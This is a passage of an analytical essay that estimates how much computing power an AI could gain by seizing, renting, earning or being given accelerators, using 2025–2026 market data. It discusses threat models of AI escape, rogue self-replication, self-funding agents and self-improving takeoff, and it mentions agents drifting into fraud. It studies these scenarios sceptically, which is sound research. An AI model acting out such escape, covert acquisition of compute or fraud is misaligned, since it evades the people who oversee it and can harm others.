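The count covers accelerators from five large designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and leaves out phones and home computers. Epoch AI rates each chip by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by an H100's, but real performance can differ a good deal from this rating. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw compute grew only 2.6-fold. An AI that moved from old accelerators to new ones could therefore run more copies of itself than k alone implies.

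Few of these chips are likely to be idle. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than supply. To get accelerators, an AI will usually have to take them from work that somebody is already paying for.

### Who has the chips

A few companies own most of this hardware. By the count in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. The count is incomplete because it puts a significant minority of chips under "Other" and leaves out chips smuggled into China.

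Most of the chips are also in one country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Chinese production is unlikely to change this soon. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI compute as the United States in 2026.

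The companies that own the most compute are not always the ones that use it to build leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Google and Meta own huge amounts of compute but use much of it for other things, such as choosing which posts and ads people see. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute five leading developers had for research, training and inference. The last column below divides the total sold, 20 million H100-equivalents, by each developer's compute.

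| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 per cent range | Largest possible k |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 13 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 17 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 20 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 33 |

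With a million H100-equivalents, a developer could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. The five developers together had only about 6 million, a little under a third of all the chips sold. Smaller AI companies, people running open-weight models, and systems for video, biology, robotics and recommendations probably use much of the rest.

No single site holds more than a small part of the total. The largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026). SpaceX is aiming for about 1.4 million H100-equivalents there, which would be less than 3 per cent of 50 million. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 500,000 at the end of 2025. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. If Liang's figure is right, nearly three quarters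 of the world's AI compute is outside the sixty or so largest sites, so an AI would need access to a great many sites to acquire most of it.

### Three starting points

Yudkowsky's imagined AI of 2008 ran on a thousand CPUs. At Sotala's 10^11 operations a second for a top personal computer, the whole cluster performed 10^14. One H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so the cluster was worth about a twentieth of an H100. Against a stock of 50 million, k could be as high as a billion. (The comparison flatters the H100, which is some thirty times slower at the high-precision arithmetic that many scientific programs need.)

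By the same conversion, the 5,000-fold gain in Yudkowsky's story would now take only 250 H100-equivalents, or about thirty servers with eight accelerators each. But the AI would have to start on a twentieth of an accelerator, and no known AI that can do useful AI research runs on so little. The scenario made more sense when people thought that general intelligence might need only the right algorithm. For a modern cluster of a thousand H100s, the limit on k is 50,000.

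An open-weight model is a more realistic example of an AI with little hardware. Suppose a small group runs one on four servers with eight H100s each. The group has 32 H100-equivalents, so k could be as high as 1.6 million. Gaining access to Colossus 2 alone, at its planned size, would multiply the group's hardware by more than 40,000.

An AI that can already use a leading developer's fleet has much less computing power to gain. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and Epoch AI expected it to grow by about the same factor in 2026, to about 7 million H100-equivalents. That would put the limit on k at about 7, down from 11 a year earlier.

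To compare these multiples with ordinary growth, let g be the factor by which the world's stock grows each year. The stock then takes

ln k / ln g

years to grow k-fold. The table uses both of Epoch AI's growth rates.

| Starting hardware | H100-equivalents | Largest possible k | Years of growth at 3.3-fold | Years of growth at 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 CPUs in 2008 | 0.05 | 1 billion | 17 | 23 |
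| Open-weight model on four servers | 32 | 1.6 million | 12 | 16 |
| Leading developer's fleet, late 2026 | 7 million | 7 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The longer periods are only a measure of size, since the world could not keep up such growth for that long without an economic transformation. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output.

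The differences are just as large for Yudkowsky's fifty years of planned improvements. If the AI on four servers somehow got every accelerator in the world, and its speed rose in proportion, it would finish in about 17 minutes. With his lower exponent of 0.25, it would need about 17 months. If the AI with a leading developer's fleet got every accelerator, it would still need seven years in the proportional case and about 31 years at the lower exponent, so the extra hardware alone would not produce a fast takeoff.

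Actual transfers of hardware are far below the limit. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's older data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That was about a quarter of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025, so this part of the deal had a k of 1.25. The world's stock grows by the same factor in a little over two months.

The limit is lower for an AI that acts lawfully, because many owners do not rent out their chips. The article *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the same 20 million H100-equivalents and subtracts sales to China and to companies with no cloud business, which leaves about 16 million. After further deductions, including compute set aside for leading American developers, about 9 million are commercially available. Had OpenAI rented all of it at the end of 2025, its k would have been about 6.

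The proportion by which leading developers could expand their computing power by acquiring more from outside may keep falling. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's stock triples. Within five years they have about 80 per cent. Even if they then acquired all the rest, their combined compute would grow by only a quarter.

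### Why wouldn't the AI's makers have used the hardware already?

AIs that start on very little hardware could multiply their computing power the most, but a participant in the 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book raised a doubt that applies most to them. If cheap hardware can partly make up for poor software, an AI's makers should have bought a lot of it long before the AI reached human level.

The participant made a similar argument about reading. An AI that could read the Internet at enormous speed would probably have read most of it before reaching human level, so it might have little left to learn that way afterwards. These gains look huge only if the AI reaches human level without having used any of them. Since nobody needs a human-level AI to exploit them, it would be surprising if they were still available.

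This description has held up well for AI companies. They trained their models on vast amounts of Internet text long before the models could do research, and they have bought or rented computers as fast as their money allowed. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

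Another member of the group suggested two replies. The first was that extra hardware might be useless until the AI passes some threshold, just as a bigger library is useless to a system that can't read. The second was that the right algorithm might be so different from earlier ones that it does nothing until it is complete, so its makers would have had no reason to buy hardware for it. The same person acknowledged that anyone who argues this must then explain why the ability appears so suddenly.

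The history of current models gives little support to that explanation, because developers improved them gradually, using more and more compute, so hardware was useful all along. The methods Davidson describes that work only at large scale come closest to a threshold, but a company discovers them by building larger systems, by which time it already has a lot of hardware.

The second reply was that a human-level AI might earn or steal computers that its makers could never have afforded. Its proposer thought this applied to nine men in a basement but not to a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and the multiples above support that distinction. If an AI earned enough to rent 320 accelerators, the group with four servers would have eleven times its original hardware. The same 320 would make no noticeable difference to OpenAI, whose president said it would spend $50 billion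 on compute in 2026.

The exchange did not cover open-weight models. Running a model takes much less compute than training it, so a fairly capable AI can start out with 32 accelerators and have a great deal more compute to gain. But everyone else has the model too. If it could turn a large amount of compute into rapid self-improvement, a company that already had the compute could have used it that way first. A stolen copy of an unreleased model would have fewer competitors, but one of them would be its developer, which would have far more accelerators.

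The objection is weaker if the developer has the hardware but chooses not to use it for this purpose, perhaps because it considers unrestricted self-improvement too dangerous. An escaped copy might then use outside computers for the self-improvement that the developer had refused to allow. Developers also hold back compute for ordinary business reasons. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between research and serving customers, so it could have doubled its research compute without acquiring more chips. Google DeepMind used about a third of Google's compute. These reserves are large in absolute terms, but using them would only double or triple the compute available for research.

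### Could one project outgrow the rest of the world?

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, raised a broader objection when he reviewed Bostrom's book. He found it plausible that machines would eventually be better than people at nearly all mental tasks, but he could not accept a "local explosion", in which a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources goes within weeks from a machine that one person with ordinary tools can usually beat to one that can take over the world. The project would have to improve its software faster than everyone else trying to do the same put together.

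Hanson thought of intelligence as skill at a great many mental tasks, which depends on thousands of separate modules, so there is no one place to improve it. He compared the idea of a single project inventing superintelligence to a prediction someone might make in the year 1000. Having heard that industry is coming and that it involves iron and coal, this person imagines a blacksmith forging an industry and threatening the town with it.

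He did not think feedback would solve the problem. If better software makes it easier to write still better software, it helps the rest of the world almost as much as the project. A project can keep its discoveries secret, but then it loses revenue it could have used to grow. A member of the reading group had a similar doubt about Bostrom's argument that a promising AI would attract more effort, since projects often attract new interest without coming to rival the whole world.

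A sudden gain in hardware might answer Hanson's objection, and part of his own review supports this. He believed that hardware advances drive most software innovation, because good ideas are available but have to wait until computers are cheap enough to run them. A project with far more hardware than anyone else could try those ideas early. But this answers his objection only if the project has a lot of hardware compared with the rest of the world, not just compared with what it had before.

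Suppose a project has a share s of the world's compute and takes more from other users. It has as much as everyone else combined once its share reaches one half, so it needs

k = 1/(2s)

The group with four servers would need a k of about 780,000. OpenAI, with 1.74 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, would have needed a k of 4.6. Google, which owned a quarter of the world's AI compute, would have needed a k of 2.

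Hanson's "tiny fraction" therefore no longer describes the leading projects, and the concentration of compute weakens his case to that extent. But an owner's total overstates what any one project controls. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and also runs some of Google's own models. The leading developers also have similar amounts of compute. Epoch AI's estimated ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that it isn't clear which had more. An AI at either company would face several rivals with comparable hardware and perhaps comparable AIs.

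Recent growth is a more direct test. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, so a single project can outgrow the rest of the world, at least in hardware. But OpenAI's share of the world's compute rose by only about a third that year. The fastest-growing companies also depend heavily on outsiders, as Hanson would have expected. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which helped it pay to use other companies' computers. An AI with OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would have had to take control of about 6 million more H100-equivalents to reach half the world's running compute at once. Five companies owned most of the world's supply.

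## How much could an AI buy or rent, and how quickly?

To get these machines lawfully, an AI has to raise money, find a seller, pass the seller's checks, wait for delivery and keep paying. Any of these steps could hold it up. The hard part of getting a few dozen accelerators is earning the rent, but at a few hundred thousand it becomes finding that many for sale.

### What a month of computing costs

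A month has about 730 hours. If a buyer spends B dollars a month and the price is p dollars per accelerator per hour, the number of accelerators it can keep running is

N = B / (730 · p)

With $1 million a month, an AI could rent about 457 accelerators at $3 an hour each. That is close to the price of an Nvidia H100, which rented for $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

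| Accelerator | Price per hour | Running on $1 million a month | Running on $1 billion a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | $3.00 | 457 | 457,000 |
| H100 | $2.95 | 464 | 464,000 |
| H200 | $6.88 | 199 | 199,000 |
| B200 | $9.52 | 144 | 144,000 |
| B300 | $10.85 | 126 | 126,000 |

The newer chips provide less raw arithmetic per dollar. A B200 has a little over twice the peak 8-bit speed of an H100 but costs more than three times as much. An H200 is no faster than an H100 on that measure but costs more than twice as much, presumably because it has more memory, which large models need. An AI that could do its work on older chips would get far more of them for its money.

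The AI would also have to compare sellers, because prices vary widely. In September 2026, the consultancy IntuitionLabs found that the largest cloud companies charged about $6.88 to $14.24 an hour for on-demand accelerators, while specialist sellers charged $1.99 to $6.79. A budget of $1 million a month would rent 96 accelerators at the highest of these prices and 688 at the lowest. Advertised prices are also higher than what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the hourly price of an H100 at $2.74 in actual October deals, compared with a median of $3.53 in listings from 34 providers.

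For the small group running an open-weight model on 32 H100s, $1 million a month would multiply its hardware about 15-fold, and $1 billion a month about 14,500-fold. For a developer with 7 million H100-equivalents, $1 billion a month would add less than 7 per cent to its hardware. Such spending is routine for companies of that size. Anthropic spent more than $3 billion a month on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

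### Can an AI earn the money?

In 2024 METR described a threat model it called "rogue replication", in which AI agents that nobody controls earn money, pay for compute and run more copies of themselves on it. The number of copies they could run depends on how much each one earns and how much it costs to run, and at the time there was little evidence about how much they could earn.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, return to the question with newer examples. They define a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that pays for its own operation and needs no continuing human help. It breaks even if its expected revenue R covers its costs over the same period:

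E[R] ≥ inference + tools + cloud servers + transaction fees + retries

The last term is the cost of failed attempts, and it can be the largest. If an agent succeeds at a share q of the jobs it tries, each attempt costs c, and customers pay only for successes, the agent must charge at least c/q per job to break even. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test of real freelance projects such as 3D animation and architectural design, in which leading agents delivered acceptable work about 2.5 per cent of the time. At that rate, an agent must charge at least 40 times the cost of an attempt.

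An agent whose work is accepted only once in 40 attempts might still cover its costs. One company reports that its model costs about a dollar an hour to run, so a five-hour attempt would cost $5 and the agent would break even at $200 per accepted project. Plenty of freelance work pays more than that. The bigger difficulty would be finding clients who tolerate such a high failure rate. But agents have improved a great deal since 2025, and an agent could stick to the jobs it does best, such as writing code.

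There is little evidence of what AI agents have actually earned. The clearest figure in the paper comes from a LinkedIn post by a man whose agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That figure is revenue and doesn't account for costs. With $200, an agent could rent one H100 for 68 hours, or about two-fifths of the week. Covering $1 million a month would take around 1,150 such agents, which would have to find readers for 2.3 million new posts every week.

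Some agents have been associated with much larger sums. Truth Terminal is a chatbot with its own social-media account and cryptocurrency wallet, and the BBC called it a crypto millionaire in a 2025 headline. But Qu and colleagues note that most such agents depend on a single source of income, usually a meme coin (a cryptocurrency people buy mainly as a joke or a gamble), and that a change in one platform's rules could end that income. A windfall like this could pay for a good deal of hardware once, but it is weak evidence that the agent could repeat it or that a thousand agents could do the same.

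The paper warns that an agent built to maximise revenue could discover that spam or fraud earns more than honest work, even if its developer never intended that. The paper does not estimate how much such an agent would make.

Qu and colleagues conclude that self-funding agents are a near-term possibility, though they concede there is limited evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions. In response to sceptics, they argue that an agent only needs a narrow line of work that covers its costs, even if it is bad at other things and sometimes loses money, and that falling costs make more kinds of work profitable. This is a good argument that some agent will eventually survive on its own earnings, but a much weaker argument for rapid growth, because a narrow line of work has a limited number of customers. For example, a blogging agent that breaks even can keep running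 indefinitely but may never earn enough for a second server.

### Software that rents its own servers

Spending the money is the easier half of the problem, and it may not take much intelligence. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, wrote a program that rents servers with Bitcoin and follows a few fixed rules. Each server shares freely licensed videos and holds its own wallet. Every twelve hours the program on it checks how many more days of rent it can afford:

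- With less than two days left on its lease, it sends its money to the richest other server and lets the lease run out.
- With less than 30 days left, it buys more time.
- If it could pay for a new server and still keep a reserve of roughly 80 to 115 days, it rents one, installs a copy of itself there and passes on 40 per cent of its remaining Bitcoin.

In a simulated test of this, the real program ran on a private copy of the Bitcoin network with an imitation server marketplace, so no money changed hands and every "server" was a container on a single workstation. The simulation used a real price of €98 per server for 30 days.

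In the first test, the program started with €10,000 and had no income. It grew to 33 servers within 25 simulated days, then stopped growing because no server had enough money left to pay for another. The last server expired on day 153. Copying itself did not increase the program's total server time, because €10,000 bought 3,061 server-days regardless of how many servers ran at once. Growing faster therefore meant running out of money sooner.

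In the second test, the authors supplied an income of ten times the rent, partly to make up for a fault in their test network that lost about half of all payments. The fleet lasted 510 simulated days, mostly with between 40 and 80 servers. The authors cut off the income whenever the fleet reached 60 servers because their workstation could not handle many more. Servers that kept smaller reserves made copies about 50 per cent faster while money was coming in, and they died no more often when it stopped. The authors suspect that the interruptions were too short for the smaller reserves to matter.

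So a simple program can handle renting, paying and copying, at least in a faithful imitation of the market, but it lacks customers. The researchers left revenue for later work, and their costs suggest that earning it will be hard. The fleet stored data for €241 per terabyte per month, compared with €20 to €25 from a commercial provider. The researchers think some people would pay the difference for content that no company could take down.

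These were also ordinary servers with no accelerators. Thirty days on one H100 costs about $2,100, roughly twenty times as much as thirty days on one of these servers. The €10,000 that kept 33 of them running for months would pay for one eight-H100 machine for about three weeks.

### Finding a seller and passing its checks

A program can already find sellers of computing power. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* advertises GPUs by the hour with no contract, and a programming interface for automating purchases. Qu and colleagues report that some sellers of cloud servers and model access take cryptocurrency, and Google and others have published standards for payments that software makes on its own. An AI could also pay in the usual ways by acting through a company, or through a person willing to sign for it.

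Small orders get little attention. Larger ones usually run into quotas, which limit how many accelerators one account can rent. New accounts at the big cloud companies generally start with a low quota, and customers have to ask for more and explain what they want it for. A buyer that wants thousands of accelerators will normally deal with a sales team and sign a contract. By then the seller wants to know who the customer is and whether it can pay for the whole term, even if no law requires the seller to ask.

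In a tight market, good credit matters as much as cash. Large AI companies and cloud providers could raise money more easily, so for most of 2026 they took almost all new capacity on contracts of up to five years, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese-language report on data from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Leases shorter than three years almost disappeared. Young AI companies with human founders and investors could not get the capacity they wanted, and an unknown buyer with a few weeks of income would have had lower priority still.

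### Minutes, months or years

On-demand rental is fast when capacity is available. Massed Compute says it can set up an accelerator rented by the hour in about 90 seconds and a whole physical server in one to three days. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that early in 2026 sellers had no on-demand capacity left for any type of GPU, and customers who had some would not give it up even as prices rose.

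Computing power had become easier to get by the end of the year. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. Brokers also told the outlet that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. An AI looking for a few hundred accelerators in December 2026 could probably have obtained them within days.

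Reserved clusters take longer. 凤凰网 reports that by early December, buyers could order 20,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at a time for leases starting in February 2027, a wait of about two months. SpaceX was also looking for new renters for about 50,000 H200s after Anthropic decided not to renew its lease. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) covers the same offer, and Parekh puts the asking price at about $5 an hour from early 2027. The H200s alone would give the group with four servers more than 1,500 times as much hardware.

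Large clusters with fast internal connections remained scarce despite the surplus. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that prices were falling for clusters of up to about 5,000 GPUs without such connections, while rents for large, tightly linked ones were still rising. Capacity for 1,024 or more GPUs was short even for buyers willing to pay extra, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026). An AI that wanted to run many separate copies of itself could therefore use the clusters that were getting cheaper, but to train a larger successor it would have to compete for the large, tightly linked ones that were increasingly expensive.

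Buying hardware is the slowest option. Epoch AI estimates that a large order takes six months to two years. An AI that owned its machines would not have to pay monthly rent or deal with a rental company, but it would need a building, a power supply and people to maintain them.

### More money than machines

With $1 billion a month, an AI would soon run short of chips to rent. SpaceX's 50,000 H200s would cost about $180 million a month at the asking price. An order of 20,000 GB300s would cost about $160 million a month if they rent for as much as B300s do. Renting both would leave about two-thirds of the budget unspent, and neither lot would arrive before 2027.

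According to 凤凰网, Nvidia and several partners were also preparing over 600 megawatts of capacity, most of it for leases of one to three years. Another 300 megawatts needed new tenants because changed American export rules affected the foreign customers who had been renting it. If each accelerator takes about two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the combined 900 megawatts could run roughly 450,000 accelerators. At the B300 price, $1 billion a month would pay for 126,000 of them, or 28 per cent.

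No buyer could take that much without raising the price. In the short run the number of machines is fixed, so the AI can only get them by outbidding other customers. Let x be the share of the pool it takes, and suppose that other customers cut their demand by e per cent when the price rises by 1 per cent. The price then has to rise by a factor of about

(1 − x)^(−1/e)

Nobody has a reliable figure for e, but AI companies find it hard to do without computing, so this illustration uses 0.5. Taking a fifth of the pool would then raise the price per machine by 56 per cent, and taking half would quadruple it. With $1 billion a month, the AI would get about 84,000 accelerators instead of 126,000.

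Rental prices moved more than that in 2026 without any such buyer. A B200 cost $2.31 an hour in early March and $4.95 in late April, according to the investor Tunguz (2026), and $9.52 in late November, according to EconoTimes. The two sources may be using different indexes, but on their figures, $1 million a month would have paid for 593 B200s in March, 277 in April and 144 in November. An AI on that fixed budget would have lost about three-quarters of its hardware in nine months.

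Even rich buyers could not always get the computing power they wanted. SpaceX was adding up to three gigawatts of capacity but was still trying to rent GB300s from other companies in December so that it could keep the unrented part of Colossus 2 for training. Musk said he wanted only chips that were already installed and running. SpaceX's need to advertise suggests that money alone could not produce 100,000 accelerators in a week.

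Chip makers release new supply steadily, but on their own schedule. Parekh quotes a JPMorgan estimate that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. A buyer willing to sign long contracts could get a good part of that supply over a year or two, which is how the leading developers got their chips.

### Paying the rent every month

An AI without a rich backer would have to start small and pay for its growth from its earnings. Suppose every dollar of rent brings in m dollars of revenue before the next payment is due, and the AI spends all of that revenue on renting machines. Its hardware then multiplies by m each period, so a k-fold increase takes ln k / ln m periods. With monthly payments and a 10 per cent profit (m = 1.1), Yudkowsky's 5,000-fold increase would take more than seven years. At m = 1.5, it would take 21 months.

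In the lawful version of his scenario, half of the AI's hardware earns enough to rent all of it. An AI that put all its hardware to work on the same terms would have m = 2 and would grow 5,000-fold in a little over twelve months. If customers paid every week and sellers rented by the hour, the same growth could take about twelve weeks. That would be fast for a business, but much slower than the minutes or days in Yudkowsky's scenario. The AI would also have to find 5,000 times as much work at the same pay.

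An AI's revenue per dollar of rent is unlikely to stay the same. By Parekh's figures, B200 rents rose 48 per cent between late August and late November 2026, while the price of tokens from Anthropic's models fell 49 per cent. If a business had rented B200s and sold text at Anthropic's prices, its revenue per dollar of rent would have fallen by about two-thirds, unless it got more text out of each chip. An AI that began with m = 2 would have finished the period at about 0.7, losing money on every machine.

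Competition makes thin profits hard to avoid. If an open-weight model can earn more at some job than its hardware costs to rent, other people will set it to the same job, which pushes wages down and rents up until most of the profit is gone. An AI could keep a wide margin for long only if it could do something valuable that no other system could.

Rented machines are also easy to lose. SpaceX's contracts with its big customers let either side leave on 90 days' notice, and customers who rent by the hour have even less security. If an AI missed a payment, or its provider found a better customer, it would have to move its work or shut down some of its copies.

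How far an AI could grow this way depends on how much compute it starts with. If it starts with 32 H100s, a 5,000-fold increase would bring it to 160,000 accelerators, which would rent for about $345 million a month at the late-November price. The market of early 2027 might just be able to supply that many. If it starts with 1,000, the same increase would bring it to 5 million accelerators, more than half of the compute commercially available worldwide at the end of 2025, and the rent would be nearly $11 billion a month.

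## Would people simply give it the computers?

If an AI is useful to its developer, the developer can give it more computers without the AI having to earn money to rent them. The developer already has the machines and can reassign them as soon as it expects the AI to make better use of them than their current users do. No seller has to check the buyer, nobody has to wait for delivery, and the chips are already in data centres built for AI work.

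In 2026 Anthropic's investors were in effect buying computers for an AI to use in improving AI, and doing so openly. By the time it published a prospectus in October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and committed to spend roughly $800 billion on compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

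### How a developer divides its compute

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said in a May 2026 podcast interview (Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao*, 2026) that the company meets daily to divide its compute among developing models, helping its own staff work faster, and serving customers. According to a transcript of the interview, Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic sets a minimum for model development and will not go below it even if customers become harder to serve. Above that minimum, each team explains what it would do with more compute, and the company compares the likely returns.

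Rao gave no percentages. The best public figures are still those for OpenAI. If OpenAI divided its research compute in 2025 as it had in 2024, about 50 per cent of its total compute served customers, 45 per cent ran experiments and 5 per cent trained the finished models.

None of these categories is "AI-run research". An AI doing research would use compute both for its own thinking, which is inference, and for the experiments it decides to run. A developer can therefore give it more hardware by running more copies of it, letting it launch more experiments, or both.

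### Six times the hardware without a new chip

Suppose a developer uses 10 per cent of its fleet for AI-run research and raises this to 60 per cent. If f₁ is the old share and f₂ the new one, the hardware multiple is

k = f₂ / f₁ = 0.6 / 0.1 = 6

The most a developer could ever achieve this way is 1/f₁, or tenfold in this example.

A sixfold gain involves an enormous amount of hardware, even though it is much smaller than Yudkowsky's 5,000. In a fleet of 7 million H100-equivalents, about what Epoch AI expected OpenAI to have at the end of 2026, the AI's share would rise from 700,000 to 4.2 million. The extra 3.5 million is 70 times the number of H200s that SpaceX was trying to rent out in December. At the late-November price of an H100, renting them would cost about $7.5 billion a month, assuming that many were available.

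The multiple of six exaggerates how much faster research would go, because some of the reassigned machines may have been doing research already. The table starts from an invented but plausible split and shows two ways to reach 60 per cent.

| Use of the fleet | Before | All taken from customers | Mostly taken from human-led research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| Research led by people | 40% | 40% | 0% |
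| AI-run research | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| All research | 50% | 100% | 60% |
| k for AI-run research | – | 6 | 6 |
| k for all research | – | 2 | 1.2 |

If the developer cuts off all its customers, its research compute doubles. If it mostly gives the AI machines that its own researchers were using, research compute rises by only a fifth, and the main change is that an AI now decides what to run. That could still matter a great deal if the AI chooses better experiments than people do, but the gain would then come mostly from the AI's skill, not the extra hardware.

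Greenblatt's formula, with its exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, gives a rough estimate of the effect. In the middle case, where the customers lose all their compute, progress becomes about 1.4 times as fast if the developer spends all of the extra compute on experiments. Suppose instead that AIs already do all the research, that their original 10 per cent went entirely on thinking, and that the developer uses the extra compute to run six times as many of them. Progress then becomes at most 2.7 times as fast, and probably less, because six copies are worth less than one researcher working six times as quickly. At 2.7 times the speed, Yudkowsky's fifty years of work would still take almost 19 years.

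Ordinary growth would soon provide the same hardware. At OpenAI's recent rate of growth, a developer could keep AI-run research at 10 per cent of its fleet and reach the same sixfold increase in a little over 15 months, whereas reassignment would provide it immediately.

### How quickly capacity can move

Rao remarked that nobody can order a gigawatt of compute and have it delivered next week. But reassigning existing capacity mostly means changing which software runs on it. Rao said that Anthropic can adjust its allocation "on a relatively short time horizon" because it uses Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips interchangeably. The company spent several years on the software that makes this possible, so a developer without such software might find that the machines serving its customers do not suit its research.

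Training a model and running it for customers are also becoming more similar. Much recent training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Rao described this as basically inference inside a sandbox with a reward attached. A machine that can answer customers' questions can therefore also do much of this training.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an unplanned test that provides the best measurement of how fast compute moves between projects. Early evidence suggested that a new model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities, so on 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on it to more secure environments. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall.

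OpenAI did not publish the size of either group, but the percentages imply that the other models had started with about 2.9 times as much compute as Astra:

0.85 × 0.592 / 0.172 ≈ 2.9

So Astra-class models had about a quarter of the compute in these workloads, and about 13 per cent of the total moved to other models within a week. At that pace, the 50-point shift in the example would take about four weeks.

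The comparison is imperfect. OpenAI's researchers were moving machines between research jobs, which is easier than taking them from paying customers. But they were also reacting to a restriction they had not chosen, and a company that had planned the change could probably have moved faster. Either way, a delay of days or weeks is far shorter than the one to two years it takes to build a large data centre.

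### How much AI agents already use

Developers have already begun to hand over hardware gradually. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI agents a day, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day. Until June, OpenAI's researchers worked more hours than their agents. By August, the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

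Those figures soon went out of date. In November OpenAI released a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises its findings for October. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day, roughly four times as much as in August. Agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, equivalent to nearly two agents running around the clock for each person.

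At $2.95 an hour per H100, $2,400 a day would rent about 34 H100s around the clock. The actual amount of hardware is probably smaller, since OpenAI's prices presumably include a profit. Even so, one typical researcher's agents may use about as much compute as the entire small group with four servers.

Running these agents still takes only a small part of the fleet. If every researcher's agents used 34 H100s, OpenAI would need more than 20,000 researchers before the agents used a tenth of the 7 million. The average is higher than the median because a few people use so much, but it would have to be many times higher for the agents to take up a large share of the fleet. This total leaves out the experiments that agents help run, which could use far more compute. OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments in August than at any time since its records began in January 2025, although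 they also had more compute available.

The amount of extra hardware agents get should depend on how well they use it. Without human intervention, agents completed 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Researchers had changed what they delegated, so part of the improvement may come from their learning which tasks to hand over. Success varied widely by type of work. OpenAI found that agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models.

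OpenAI's staff seem to value the agents highly despite the failures. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. A manager who means this would presumably also give up a lot of other computing to keep them. Others complained about poor research judgement and "AI slop". People came up with the ideas that OpenAI sampled from GPT-6 Astra's development, though its coding agent helped produce key insights for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

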